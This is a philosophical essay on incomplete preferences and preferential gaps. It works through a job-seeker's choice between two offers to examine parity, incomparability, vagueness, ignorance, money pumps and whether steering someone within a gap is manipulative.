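# Incomplete preferences, parity and manipulation: does steering someone between options they cannot rank make them incoherent?

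## Preferences with gaps, and the question about steering

Someone with two job offers, one better paid and the other with more free time, may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. Decision theorists say that she has incomplete preferences, because there is at least one pair of options she does not rank. The usual theory of rational choice forbids this. Its Completeness axiom requires that an agent weakly prefer at least one of any two options to the other, meaning that she likes it at least as much. Many philosophers think that a person can break this axiom and be perfectly rational. Others disagree, and their best-known argument is that someone else could steer such a person, through steps she doesn't object to, into an outcome worse than one she could have kept.

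Suppose that the job-seeker takes her two offers to a careers adviser who wants her to accept the better-paid one, perhaps because his agency earns more commission on it. He talks about that job first and leaves its contract on top of the pile, and she signs it. He has told her nothing false and changed nothing about either job. But he has steered her, meaning that he has deliberately made her more likely to choose one option without changing what either option is worth to her. Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, discusses a similar case, in which a nudge (a small change in how options are presented that predictably affects choices) leads someone with no settled preference between careers to become a lawyer.

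On one view, an influence on a person's desires is manipulative only if it aims to make those desires less coherent, that is, to make them fit together less well. Whether the adviser has made the job-seeker less coherent depends on what it means for a preference to be missing.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

A preference, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is a person's own evaluation of one thing relative to another. Logicians usually start from weak preference and build the other notions out of it. Write A ≽ B for "she likes A at least as much as B". That may hold or fail, and so may B ≽ A, which makes four cases:

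| Does A ≽ B hold? | Does B ≽ A hold? | Her state |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She strictly prefers A |
| No | Yes | She strictly prefers B |
| Yes | Yes | She is indifferent |
| No | No | She has a preferential gap |

Completeness requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair, so it rules out only the bottom row. Whether she is indifferent between two options or has a gap, she strictly prefers neither. But these are different states, and the distinction is old. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms include Completeness, was tempted to leave some pairs of acts unranked. Liu reports that Savage thought this would express feelings of "indecision or vacillation, which we may be reluctant to identify with indifference".

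All this assumes that preference is a state of mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define it by choice instead, so that a consumer who picks one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another counts as preferring the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson all the way. They don't have to, which matters here because the revealed-preference framework assumes Completeness from the start and so has no room for gaps, as Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. If signing a contract for a job were the same thing as preferring that job, the signature would show that there was no gap, so the adviser could not have steered anyone inside one.

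### Why a small bonus tells the two apart

The standard test for whether a person is indifferent between two options or has a gap in her preferences is to improve one option slightly. In *How to Make Hard Choices*, Chang (2015) imagines a choice between becoming an investment banker and becoming a graphic artist, where neither job is better than the other. The bank then adds 500 dollars a month to its offer. This improves the banking job but need not make it better than the artist's job. If it doesn't, the two original jobs were not equally good, because improving one of two equally good things makes it better than the other.

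The same reasoning works for preferences. If a person is indifferent between A and B, and strictly prefers A+, the improved version of A, to A, then by transitivity (the principle that such rankings carry over from one pair to the next) she must strictly prefer A+ to B. So if she does not prefer A+ to B, she was not indifferent between A and B. Since she did not prefer either of them, she had a gap in her preferences. Wang calls this the small improvement test.

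The improvement has to be small, because a large enough one will usually give the person a preference. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves them for different reasons. If someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she prefers neither the trade nor what she has. A fifth matchstick makes the trade better, but she still prefers neither. Yet she would happily give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. Mira can compare marbles with matchsticks when the terms are lopsided enough, but her preferences have gaps for trades in between.

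Gaps also don't come from the options alone. One of Wang's examples is a choice between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between these bundles while another has a gap, because their preferences differ. Gaps can occur in grave choices, as in the classic case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, but Wang finds the same structure in a choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. How the options themselves are related in such cases is a separate and disputed question. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that they are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good.

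### Two jobs in numbers

A small model makes the job-seeker's position exact. Job A scores 8 on income and 4 on free time, and job B scores 4 on income and 8 on free time. To get an overall score, she gives income some weight w between 0 and 1 and gives free time the rest:

- Job A: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- Job B: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w
- A minus B: 8w − 4

Any weight on income from 0.4 to 0.6 seems acceptable to her, and none seems more right than the others. At 0.6 job A scores higher, by 6.4 to 5.6, and at 0.4 job B scores higher by the same margin. Across the range, A's score minus B's runs from −0.8 to +0.8. If she had settled on one weight, her preferences would have no gap. At exactly 0.5, for example, both jobs score 6 and she would be indifferent.

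The natural rule for turning a range of scores into a preference is that she weakly prefers one option to another if it scores at least as high under every weight she accepts. A difference between jobs A and B that runs from −0.8 to +0.8 then leaves a gap in her preferences. She weakly prefers neither job to the other, because B scores higher at a weight of 0.4 and A scores higher at 0.6.

Economists use rules of this kind. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), a person weakly prefers one lottery to another when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function she has in mind, and she reserves judgment when two of those functions conflict. Each weight the job-seeker accepts corresponds to one such function. Researchers who build decision aids use nearly the same arithmetic. The rule in *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria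 decision aiding* (2024) leaves it undecided whether one option is at least as good as another when the lowest possible difference is below zero and the highest is zero or above.

The range represents different things in these models. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) uses the term "robust" for methods in which the analyst has limited information about a decision-maker and counts a preference as certain only if it holds in every model that fits that information. The range may then reflect the analyst's ignorance, and the decision-maker may have a complete ranking that nobody has elicited yet. The job-seeker's range, by contrast, consists of weights she accepts herself, and there need be no hidden true weight among them.

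Gaps can also arise when no weights are unsettled. Cailloux and Destercke give an example with a veto. One option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls short by two points or more on any criterion. Suppose two options score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The first does better on only one criterion, which isn't enough. The second does better on two but is two points behind on the third, so the veto applies. Neither option therefore counts as at least as good as the other.

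### Souring and sweetening

A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in some respect the person cares about and otherwise the same, and a sweetening is one that is certainly better in such a respect. The terms come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), and the usual notation is A− for a souring of A and A+ for a sweetening. For the job-seeker, the souring is a one-off charge for taking job A. She scores it separately from the salary, so it takes the same number of points off the total whichever weight she uses. The sweetening is a bonus that she scores in the same way. The table shows how each version of job A compares with job B.

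| Version of job A | Minus B at weight 0.4 | Minus B at weight 0.5 | Minus B at weight 0.6 | Her state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A as it stands | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | Gap |
| Souring of 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | Gap |
| Souring of 1 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | Prefers B |
| Sweetening of 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 | Gap |
| Sweetening of 1 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | Prefers A+ |

A charge of 0.3 points on job A leaves the gap in place, because A still scores higher at the top of the job-seeker's range of weights. A charge of 1 point removes the gap, because job B then scores higher at every weight she accepts. The threshold is 0.8 points. By contrast, someone with a fixed weight of 0.5 starts out indifferent, so any charge, however small, makes her prefer job B. The job-seeker strictly prefers job A without the 0.3-point charge to job A with it, but she has no preference between either of them and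 job B.

Gustafsson stipulates that a gap must survive some souring. If even the smallest souring would produce a preference, he treats the pair as a case of indifference. His reason is practical. Suppose someone's preferences satisfy the standard theory, and we relabel every indifference as a gap but change nothing else. She would act exactly as before and be no easier to exploit. The notion of a gap makes a practical difference because a gap can persist when one option is made worse.

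A person closes a gap when she comes to prefer one of the two options. In the model, the job-seeker can do this by narrowing her range of weights. If she decides that income deserves a weight of at least 0.55, A minus B runs from +0.4 to +0.8 and she prefers job A. If she decides on 0.45 at most, she prefers job B by the same margins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by how their gaps could close. Some gaps can close in only one way, typically because the person has a ranking that she has not yet found by reflection. Others could close in several ways, and it is undetermined which. Still others cannot close at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. The job-seeker's gap could close in more than one way, because she could settle on either a higher or a lower weight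 for income.

### Money pumps, coherence and manipulation

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, who knows the series in advance, to pay for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson introduces the idea with a newly hired professor whose preferences run in a circle. He prefers an assistant professorship to a full one because it pays more, an associate professorship to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him 20 dollars per switch, so after three switches he is back to his original contract and 60 dollars poorer. With a gap in preferences, two exchanges are enough. Suppose the job-seeker holds job A and is offered job B in exchange. She does not prefer A to B, so she has no preference against the exchange. She is then offered A−, which is job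 A with the 0.3-point charge, in exchange for B, and again she has no preference against it. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with job A and a charge, when she could have kept job A without one.

Whether a route like that makes her irrational depends on the kind of rationality at issue. Philosophers distinguish substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons, from structural rationality, or coherence, which is having attitudes that fit together. Betting one's life savings on a horse is substantively irrational. In an example of structural irrationality from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), someone intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. Her attitudes do not fit together, whether or not the groceries are worth the trip. Similarly, people who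 disagree about whether the job-seeker cares too much about money, a substantive question, can still discuss the structural question of whether it makes sense for her to prefer A to A− while ranking neither against B.

Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is, but one influential idea is that a manipulator leads someone away from an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) traces a version of it to Robert Noggle, who proposed in 1996 that manipulative action tries to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Anne Barnhill's later version adds that the person falls short in ways that typically do not serve her own interests. A belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, and an emotion does if it does not suit the situation. The ideal for a desire is less obvious. One candidate is coherence,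 which gives the coherence standard of manipulation: an influence on desires is manipulative only if it aims to make the person's desires or preferences less coherent. By that standard, whether the adviser manipulated the job-seeker depends on what he was trying to do to her preferences. He may have wanted only her signature and been content for her to go on accepting every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, or he may have wanted to narrow that range until job A came out ahead.

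## What a gap between two options could be: parity, incomparability, vagueness or ignorance

The job-seeker ranks neither job above the other, but that doesn't settle how the jobs themselves compare. One may be better without her knowing it. It may be indefinite which is better, as it can be indefinite whether a man is bald. They may compare in some way other than "better", "worse" or "equally good", or they may not compare at all. Philosophers who disagree about these possibilities mostly start from the same argument.

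### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, imagines someone who tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and considers which tastes better to her. The coffee is sharp and pungent, and the tea is warm and fragrant. The argument has three premises:

1. The tea tastes neither better nor worse to her than the coffee.
2. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the original tea.
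3. The more fragrant tea would not taste better to her than the coffee.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that the two original drinks don't taste equally good, by the same reasoning as in the case of the banker and the graphic artist. Premise 1 already rules out that one tastes better or worse than the other, so none of the three standard relations holds between them.

Nobody in the debate objects to premise 2. The four readings of the case differ over the other two premises or over what follows from them.

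| Reading | Premises 1 and 3 | How the drinks compare |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Both true | In a fourth way |
| Incomparability | Both true | Not at all |
| Vagueness | Neither is definitely true | It is indefinite which standard relation holds |
| Ignorance | At least one is false | One standard relation holds, but we don't know which |

On the ignorance reading, premise 1 is false if either drink in fact tastes better, and premise 3 is false if they taste equally good. On the vagueness reading, each weight the job-seeker accepts can be treated as one admissible way of making "better job" precise. Premise 1, applied to the jobs, is true only at a weight of 0.5, where the jobs tie. But at that weight a bonus of 0.3 points makes job A better than job B, so premise 3 is false. Each premise is true at some weight, but no weight makes them all true.

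The argument also relies on transitivity, and Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that it gives a reason to drop Completeness only to people who already have a reason to trust transitivity more. Raleigh shows that the argument can be reversed by starting from Completeness. In the drinks example, she prefers neither tea to the coffee, nor the coffee to either tea. By Completeness, she must then be indifferent between the coffee and each of the teas. But she prefers one tea to the other, so transitivity fails. The small-improvement argument therefore persuades only people who are surer of transitivity than of Completeness, though that includes most of the philosophers in this debate.

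*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows formally that the small-improvement argument is one of three possible "small amendment arguments", all with the same conclusion. It distinguishes a strong and a weak version and derives the exact conditions of rationality under which they reveal that a preference or value relation is incomplete. It also finds that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that one can even argue they do so only if the underlying relation is complete. The drinks example suggests why. If the taster's preferences are complete, her attitudes violate transitivity, as in the reversed argument. If her preferences are incomplete, her attitudes are consistent, and she can still choose a drink that is not worse than any other on offer.

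### Parity

For Chang, two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that specifies how they are related and not merely how they aren't. She thinks many philosophers skip a step when they conclude that two options are incomparable because neither is better and they aren't equally good. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would have to call two equally good things incomparable, because he would be overlooking equality. People who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" may be overlooking a fourth relation in the same way.

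To show that comparable things can fall outside the standard three, she offers what she calls the chaining argument. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, lays it out in numbered premises, roughly as follows:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart is far more creative.
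3. A chain of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each is slightly better than the one before in a single respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, he is comparable with the next.
5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. By premise 1 they don't compare in any of the standard ways, so they compare in a fourth way, which Chang calls parity.

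The argument depends mainly on premise 4. Chang finds it hard to believe that a slight change in one respect could make two very different things incomparable when they were comparable before, but she grants that it sometimes can. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one outcome is better than another only if someone gains and nobody loses. An outcome that gives two people (10, 10) is then better than one that gives them (10, 9). If the first person loses one point in the better outcome, it becomes (9, 10), which is incomparable with (10, 9). Chang therefore limits premise 4 to cases where the relevant respects can be balanced against each other.

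Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that this is exactly what is in dispute. Suppose career A scores 10 on salary and 5 on working environment, while career B scores 5 and 10. A third career, which scores 1 on salary and 5 on environment, is worse than B in both respects, so we can tell that it is worse overall without weighing one respect against the other. If its salary score then rises point by point to match A's, it becomes better than B on salary once it passes 5, but remains worse on environment. Comparing the two now requires a trade-off, and the first comparison doesn't show that this trade-off is possible, because it didn't need one. Chang could instead start the chain with a career that pays a few cents more than B but has a far worse environment. Boot replies that we can ignore a few cents, so this comparison needs no weighing either.

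Elson objects that the chaining argument resembles a sorites, an argument that relies on a vague word. For example, someone with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so a millionaire is not rich. Chang anticipated this objection and replied that hard cases like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "better" or "equally good". Elson grants this for the sake of argument but suggests that "comparable" may be vague. A range of sculptors may be definitely incomparable with Mozart, even if it is vague where that range ends. Premise 4 would then look true at every link for the same reason that one more pound never seems to make anyone rich. If "comparable" is precise instead, Elson argues, the chaining argument either begs the question or has no force against an opponent.

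The job-seeker ranks the jobs when job A carries a charge of 0.8 points but not when the charge is 0.7, so a change of a tenth of a point can take the pair from ranked to unranked. Chang can accept this, because options on a par are also unranked. But she needs a reason why such a change could never make the options incomparable, and premise 4 offers none beyond its intuitive appeal. The chaining argument therefore doesn't establish parity, though parity may still exist.

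### Incomparability

Joseph Raz, who used the small-improvement argument in the 1980s, thought that it settled the matter. Andersson and Herlitz report in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that, under his test, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" for the same thing, but in *Hard Choices* Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things with no common unit of measurement. Things can lack such a unit and still be comparable. No unit measures what apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to someone's well-being, yet the achievement plainly contributes more.

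Raz also argued that some options are incomparable because people who value them properly won't trade them. Being a good spouse or friend, he thought, partly means refusing to treat time with the other person as something one might exchange for money. Someone who had a price for it would not have that relationship. But this argument can't explain the coffee and the tea, or two ordinary jobs, because people can trade these off and still value them properly.

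A difference in kind is also not enough to make two options incomparable. Talentlessi's sculpture differs in kind from Mozart's music as much as Michelangelo's does, yet Talentlessi is clearly less creative than Mozart. So Raz has to hold that options are incomparable when neither is poor enough to be clearly worse than the other.

Parity and incomparability both require that all three standard comparisons are false, but it is not obvious that people judge them all false. According to *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, someone who tastes Chang's two drinks is reluctant to agree that either is better or that they are equal. This reluctance is a weaker commitment than calling all three claims false, and it would also be natural if the claims were neither definitely true nor definitely false.

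### Vagueness

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, John Broome distinguishes soft from hard incommensurateness. It is soft when it is indefinite how two things compare, and hard when definitely neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and travelling to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose the journey could be anything from very safe to very dangerous. If it is safe enough, leaving is definitely better, and if it is dangerous enough, staying is definitely better. In between there are bound to be borderline cases, because "better" is vague. Broome disputes that there is also a hard zone in the middle.

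He once had a short argument against such a zone, based on what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Now suppose there is a hard zone, and consider a journey at its upper edge, where staying is definitely not better than leaving, but it is borderline whether leaving is better than staying. By the principle, leaving is definitely better, so the case is not borderline. The upper edge of a hard zone would therefore have to be sharp, which is hard to believe when "better" is a vague word.

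Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. For his holidays he prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no further difference to him. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and therefore definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, though he thinks it may hold in common cases.

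Broome relies more on gradation. As the journey gets safer, leaving should compare better and better with staying, even inside the zone where neither is definitely better. Vagueness explains how this can happen. Job A is better than job B at every weight above 0.5, which covers half of the range the job-seeker accepts. With a charge of 0.3 points, job A is better only at weights above 0.5375, a little under a third of the range. The charge brings job A closer to being definitely worse than job B without making it so. In a hard zone, both versions of job A would be definitely not better and definitely not worse than job B, so the charge would not change how job A compares with job B. Broome admits that gradation might have another source and calls this evidence inconclusive.

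Chang's main objection is that people settle these cases differently from borderline cases of vague words. Suppose Jack must sort things by whether a word applies to them, and the result has no consequences. If Herbert is borderline bald, Jack may flip a coin, and if Jill classifies Herbert differently, they don't really disagree. But if Jack must decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin flip would be out of place, and if Jill answers differently, they have something to argue about. One could reply that Jack and Jill are only weighting the things that make someone creative differently, just as they might draw the line for baldness in different places. Chang thinks people also argue in earnest about the weightings, for example about whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy. She leaves open that there may be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases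 call for argument, but asks those who believe in it to explain it.

### Ignorance

Perhaps the options are ranked and we can't see how. Very different things are hard to compare, so a person who judges that neither is better may be wrong. Chang chose the example of someone tasting coffee and tea to rule out this explanation, since the taster has authority over what tastes better to her and has all the information she needs. Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee may fade while she drinks the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang answered with an example of two dresses that a person can see side by side.

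Most important choices are not matters of taste, and Chang gives a different example for these. An appointments committee studies the work of two philosophers, reads their reference letters, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says the members have positive evidence for that conclusion and do not merely lack evidence for a ranking. They may still be mistaken, but such judgements are very common, and anyone who attributes them all to error has to explain why people go wrong so regularly.

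She also has a version that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. She compares two very different careers and assumes that one extra dollar of salary can't turn the first from worse than the second into better. The first career is better with enough dollars added and worse with enough taken away, so at some salary in between it is neither. The careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the first worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and a difference of one dollar would have done what the assumption rules out. Someone who explains the gap as ignorance will deny the assumption and say that some particular dollar does make the difference, though nobody can tell which.

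In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) defend a complete ranking for every comparative in ordinary language. Under their principle, Comparability, if an adjective applies to two things at all, at least one of them is at least as good, or as funny, or as healthy, as the other. Their evidence is how people reason. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", everyone seems entitled to infer that Kyle's paper is better. But if the two papers were incomparable, or on a par, the first statement would be true and the second false. The inference seems just as safe with other adjectives, even invented ones. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that the best explanation is that Comparability is part of the logic of comparatives.

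An opponent could answer that speakers usually assume two things are comparable, which would make the inference feel safe even if it fails in hard cases. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to a different set of arguments from the same work. Those arguments start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. On that principle, two things could not be incomparable if one were good and the other were not.

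Dorr and colleagues' argument for Comparability counts against parity and incomparability. But even if Comparability is true, hard choices could be hard because of vagueness rather than ignorance. Dorr and colleagues leave open several theories of vagueness, including ones on which it is true that one of the three relations holds but indefinite which one.

### Gaps in value and gaps in preference

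A preferential gap is a fact about a person, and it can exist whether or not there is a gap in the value of the options. If income in fact deserves a weight of exactly 0.6, job A is better, but the job-seeker still has a preferential gap. Suppose instead that the jobs are on a par, and that her sister cares a great deal about money and prefers job A without hesitation. The sister then has no preferential gap, even though neither job is better. The two kinds of gap are hard to separate only in cases like the coffee and the tea, where the taster's own judgement settles what tastes better to her.

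Some philosophers tie value to preference more closely. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, as Andersson and Herlitz describe it, one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. On this account the sister makes no mistake. Dorr and colleagues reject it because it allows A to be at least as good as B, and B not to be at least as good as A, without A being better than B.

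Their own principle, which they extend from adjectives to verbs, including "like at least as much", threatens both kinds of gap. If weakly preferring job A to job B is the same as liking it at least as much, then anyone who likes both jobs weakly prefers one to the other and so has no gap. To keep gaps in preference, one has to reject the principle for verbs of this kind or deny that weak preference is just a matter of liking.

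The person's preferences can also be interpreted in more than one way. Gustafsson considers someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and is unwilling to judge that she likes either at least as much as the other. Her preferences may be incomplete, meaning that she definitely lacks a weak preference in either direction. Or they may be indeterminate, meaning that she does weakly prefer one of the careers to the other, but there is no fact about which.

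The same range of weights can represent either incomplete or indeterminate preferences. Suppose the would-be clarinettist accepts a range of weights, as the job-seeker does. By the rule that gave the job-seeker her gap, the clarinettist's preferences are incomplete. If each weight is instead one way of making her unsettled preferences precise, they are indeterminate. "She weakly prefers one career to the other" is then true at every weight, and so true without qualification, while "she weakly prefers law" is neither true nor false. Her preferences therefore satisfy completeness, and strictly speaking she has no preferential gap. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitive preferences fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may only be indeterminate.

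### What each reading implies for the chooser

If the ignorance reading is right, a job-seeker who has learned all she can and takes job A is guessing. Her guess may be reasonable, but there is a correct answer and she may have missed it. More information would be worth having, and someone who knew more could tell her which job to take.

Broome holds that neither choice is definitely permissible and that permissibility comes in degrees. Within the range where the comparison is vague, the worse an option gets, the less permissible it is to choose it. Taking job A with a small charge would be harder to defend than taking it without one, even when job B is the only alternative. Andersson and Herlitz mention a more lenient rule, also from Broome, that it is rational to choose an option if it is at least as good as every alternative on some admissible way of making "better" precise. Both jobs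 meet this condition, since each is better than the other at some weight the job-seeker accepts.

For Raz, reason can establish that both options are eligible, but the will has to decide between them. Boot explains that Raz regards such a choice as arbitrary but still justified, because the chosen option was eligible. Chang disagrees because she thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. Parity matters to her because if the jobs are on a par, they are comparable, and a justified choice between them is at least possible. In later work she adds that a person can give herself new reasons by committing to one option.

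Boot doubts that parity helps. Whether two options are on a par or incomparable, he argues, the reasons for the one a person picks don't outweigh the reasons for the other, so the choice is only incompletely justified. He is right that the job-seeker still won't know which contract to sign if we call the relation parity. But the reasons for one of two equally good options don't outweigh the reasons for the other either, and few people would say that taking one is therefore unjustified. Broome similarly says that Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide between two options, failed to be rational, since a rational chooser doesn't have to think that one option is better before taking it.

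Much of the dispute depends on what makes a choice rational. The usual standard is that the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. Andersson and Herlitz imagine a choice between an apple, a pear and an orange, where the pear is better than the orange and the apple is unranked against both. No fruit meets the usual standard. Amartya Sen's weaker standard requires only that no alternative is better than the chosen option, which permits the apple and the pear but not the orange. Chang has argued that meeting this standard is not enough to make a choice rational. If it is enough, the job-seeker may take either job. The standard rules out taking job A with a small charge when she could have it without one, but permits it when job B is the only alternative, and money pumps exploit that difference.

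## Is it incoherent to lack a preference?

Before anyone makes the job-seeker an offer, she has the attitudes that a money pump would use. She prefers job A without the 0.3-point charge to job A with it, and she has no preference between job B and either version of job A. If these attitudes make her incoherent, it should be possible to say what conflicts with what.

### What makes attitudes clash

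Attitudes are incoherent when they fail to fit together. For example, a shopper might intend to buy groceries and think this requires a bike ride, but not intend to take the ride. *Coherence as competence* gives the simpler example of a person who believes both that the world is doomed and that it isn't.

Broome treats rationality as a set of requirements on combinations like these. The shopper violates a requirement to intend whatever she believes necessary for her ends. She can meet it by deciding to get on her bike, giving up the shopping, or ceasing to believe that she needs the bike. In 2018 Alex Worsnip proposed a more general test, on which attitudes are jointly incoherent if, by their nature, anyone who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one once it is fully clear to her that she holds them together. In later work he presents the test only as a way of detecting incoherence,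 not as a definition of it.

Cyclic preferences do badly on both approaches. When all three contracts are available, Gustafsson's professor prefers another to whichever one he picks. His three preferences conflict, and dropping any one of them would end the cycle.

The job-seeker can consider all her attitudes together without that kind of strain. She may feel pressure to decide before the offers expire, but she can accept one without changing her preferences.

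A preference gap is the absence of an attitude, but an absence can still clash with the attitudes someone has. The shopper, for example, lacks an intention that her other attitudes require. None of the job-seeker's preferences require her to rank A and B. Completeness requires it anyway, and she would still violate it if she gave up every preference she has. She can satisfy completeness only by acquiring a new preference, which is not true of the requirement that the shopper violates.

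A lack of preference can still be part of an incoherent set of attitudes. Suppose the job-seeker intends to sign a contract today, intends to sign only a contract she prefers to every alternative, and knows that she prefers neither contract to the other. She can't coherently keep all three attitudes, but she could give up the policy of signing only what she prefers instead of forming a preference.

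A rival account leads to the same verdict. In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, Fullhart and Martinez propose that attitudes are coherent roughly when they could all fit the world together. To apply this to preferences, suppose that a preference fits the world when the preferred option really is better. Then the professor's preferences can't all fit, unless "better than" can be cyclic. The job-seeker's preference for A over A with the charge fits easily, and where she lacks a preference, there is no further condition for the world to meet.

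### Preference as a disposition

Completeness may also seem too demanding for a finite mind, since there are endless pairs of options and nobody has an opinion about them all. Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. He likens this to a calculator, which does not store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum with a short procedure. On this reading, a person's preferences over Lisbon and Barcelona are complete if she would rank the two on comparing them, even if she has never thought about them.

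The disposition reading answers the worry about endless opinions. It also removes many apparent gaps, but not the job-seeker's, because she has compared the two jobs at length and arrived at no ranking. A calculator that displays nothing when someone enters 7 + 5 is faulty because 7 and 5 have a sum, but if the jobs are on a par, there is no ranking for her to have missed. If one job is in fact better, she has missed something about the jobs, which is a substantive failing rather than a clash among her attitudes. The disposition reading shows that people could have complete preferences, but whether they must depends on other arguments, such as the exploitation argument that Gustafsson himself relies on.

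### An orderly theory with gaps in it

Most of expected utility theory holds without completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to the standard one of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms because he found it hard to accept even as a norm (quoted in Lederman (2023), *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

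Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed when a set of utility functions can represent such preferences. It can do so if the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms and the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. Where U is the set, the representation is:

X ≽ Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every utility function in U.

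The job-seeker's gap came from this rule, with one function in U for each weight she accepts. Let her scores be utilities, so that she values a lottery at its average score.

Her preferences are still transitive, because if X scores at least as high as Y at every weight, and Y at least as high as Z, then X scores at least as high as Z. They also satisfy Independence, the axiom that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Mixing shrinks the difference between their scores at each weight but never changes which is higher.

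She could restore completeness by weakly preferring X to Y whenever X scores at least as high at some acceptable weight, but she would then lose transitivity. She would weakly prefer job A with the 0.3-point charge to job B, because it scores higher at 0.6, and job B to job A without the charge, because B scores higher at 0.4. Yet she would not weakly prefer job A with the charge to job A without it. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the same trade-off for people with several probability distributions in mind. A "for all" rule keeps transitivity but generally loses completeness, and a "for some" rule does the reverse, so the job-seeker would have to change more than the rule to get both.

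The formula does not explain why she has several utility functions. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that a set of utilities may reflect a person's lack of confidence in her tastes, perhaps because she hasn't had time to think them through. Her preferences satisfy the same axioms whether or not more thought would shrink the set.

### Filling in the gaps

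Any transitive ordering with gaps can be extended to a complete one, a result that goes back to a theorem the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. With finitely many options, we first treat options the person is indifferent between as one option. We then pick an unranked pair, X and Y, put X above Y, and add whatever other rankings transitivity requires. This could produce a cycle only if the old ordering already put Y above X, in which case the pair was not unranked. We repeat these steps until no gaps remain. For infinite sets, the proof needs an extra assumption from set theory.

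The job-seeker's three options can be completed in several ways, depending on the weight she settles on:

| Weight on income | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Job B | Job A | Job A with the 0.3 charge |
| 0.52 | Job A | Job B | Job A with the 0.3 charge |
| 0.6 | Job A | Job A with the 0.3 charge | Job B |

Each row keeps her preference for avoiding the charge, but a single weight can turn a strict preference into a tie. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) requires only that an extension keep every weak preference. If the charge on job A is exactly 0.8 points, for example, the job-seeker strictly prefers job B, but the two jobs tie at a weight of 0.6.

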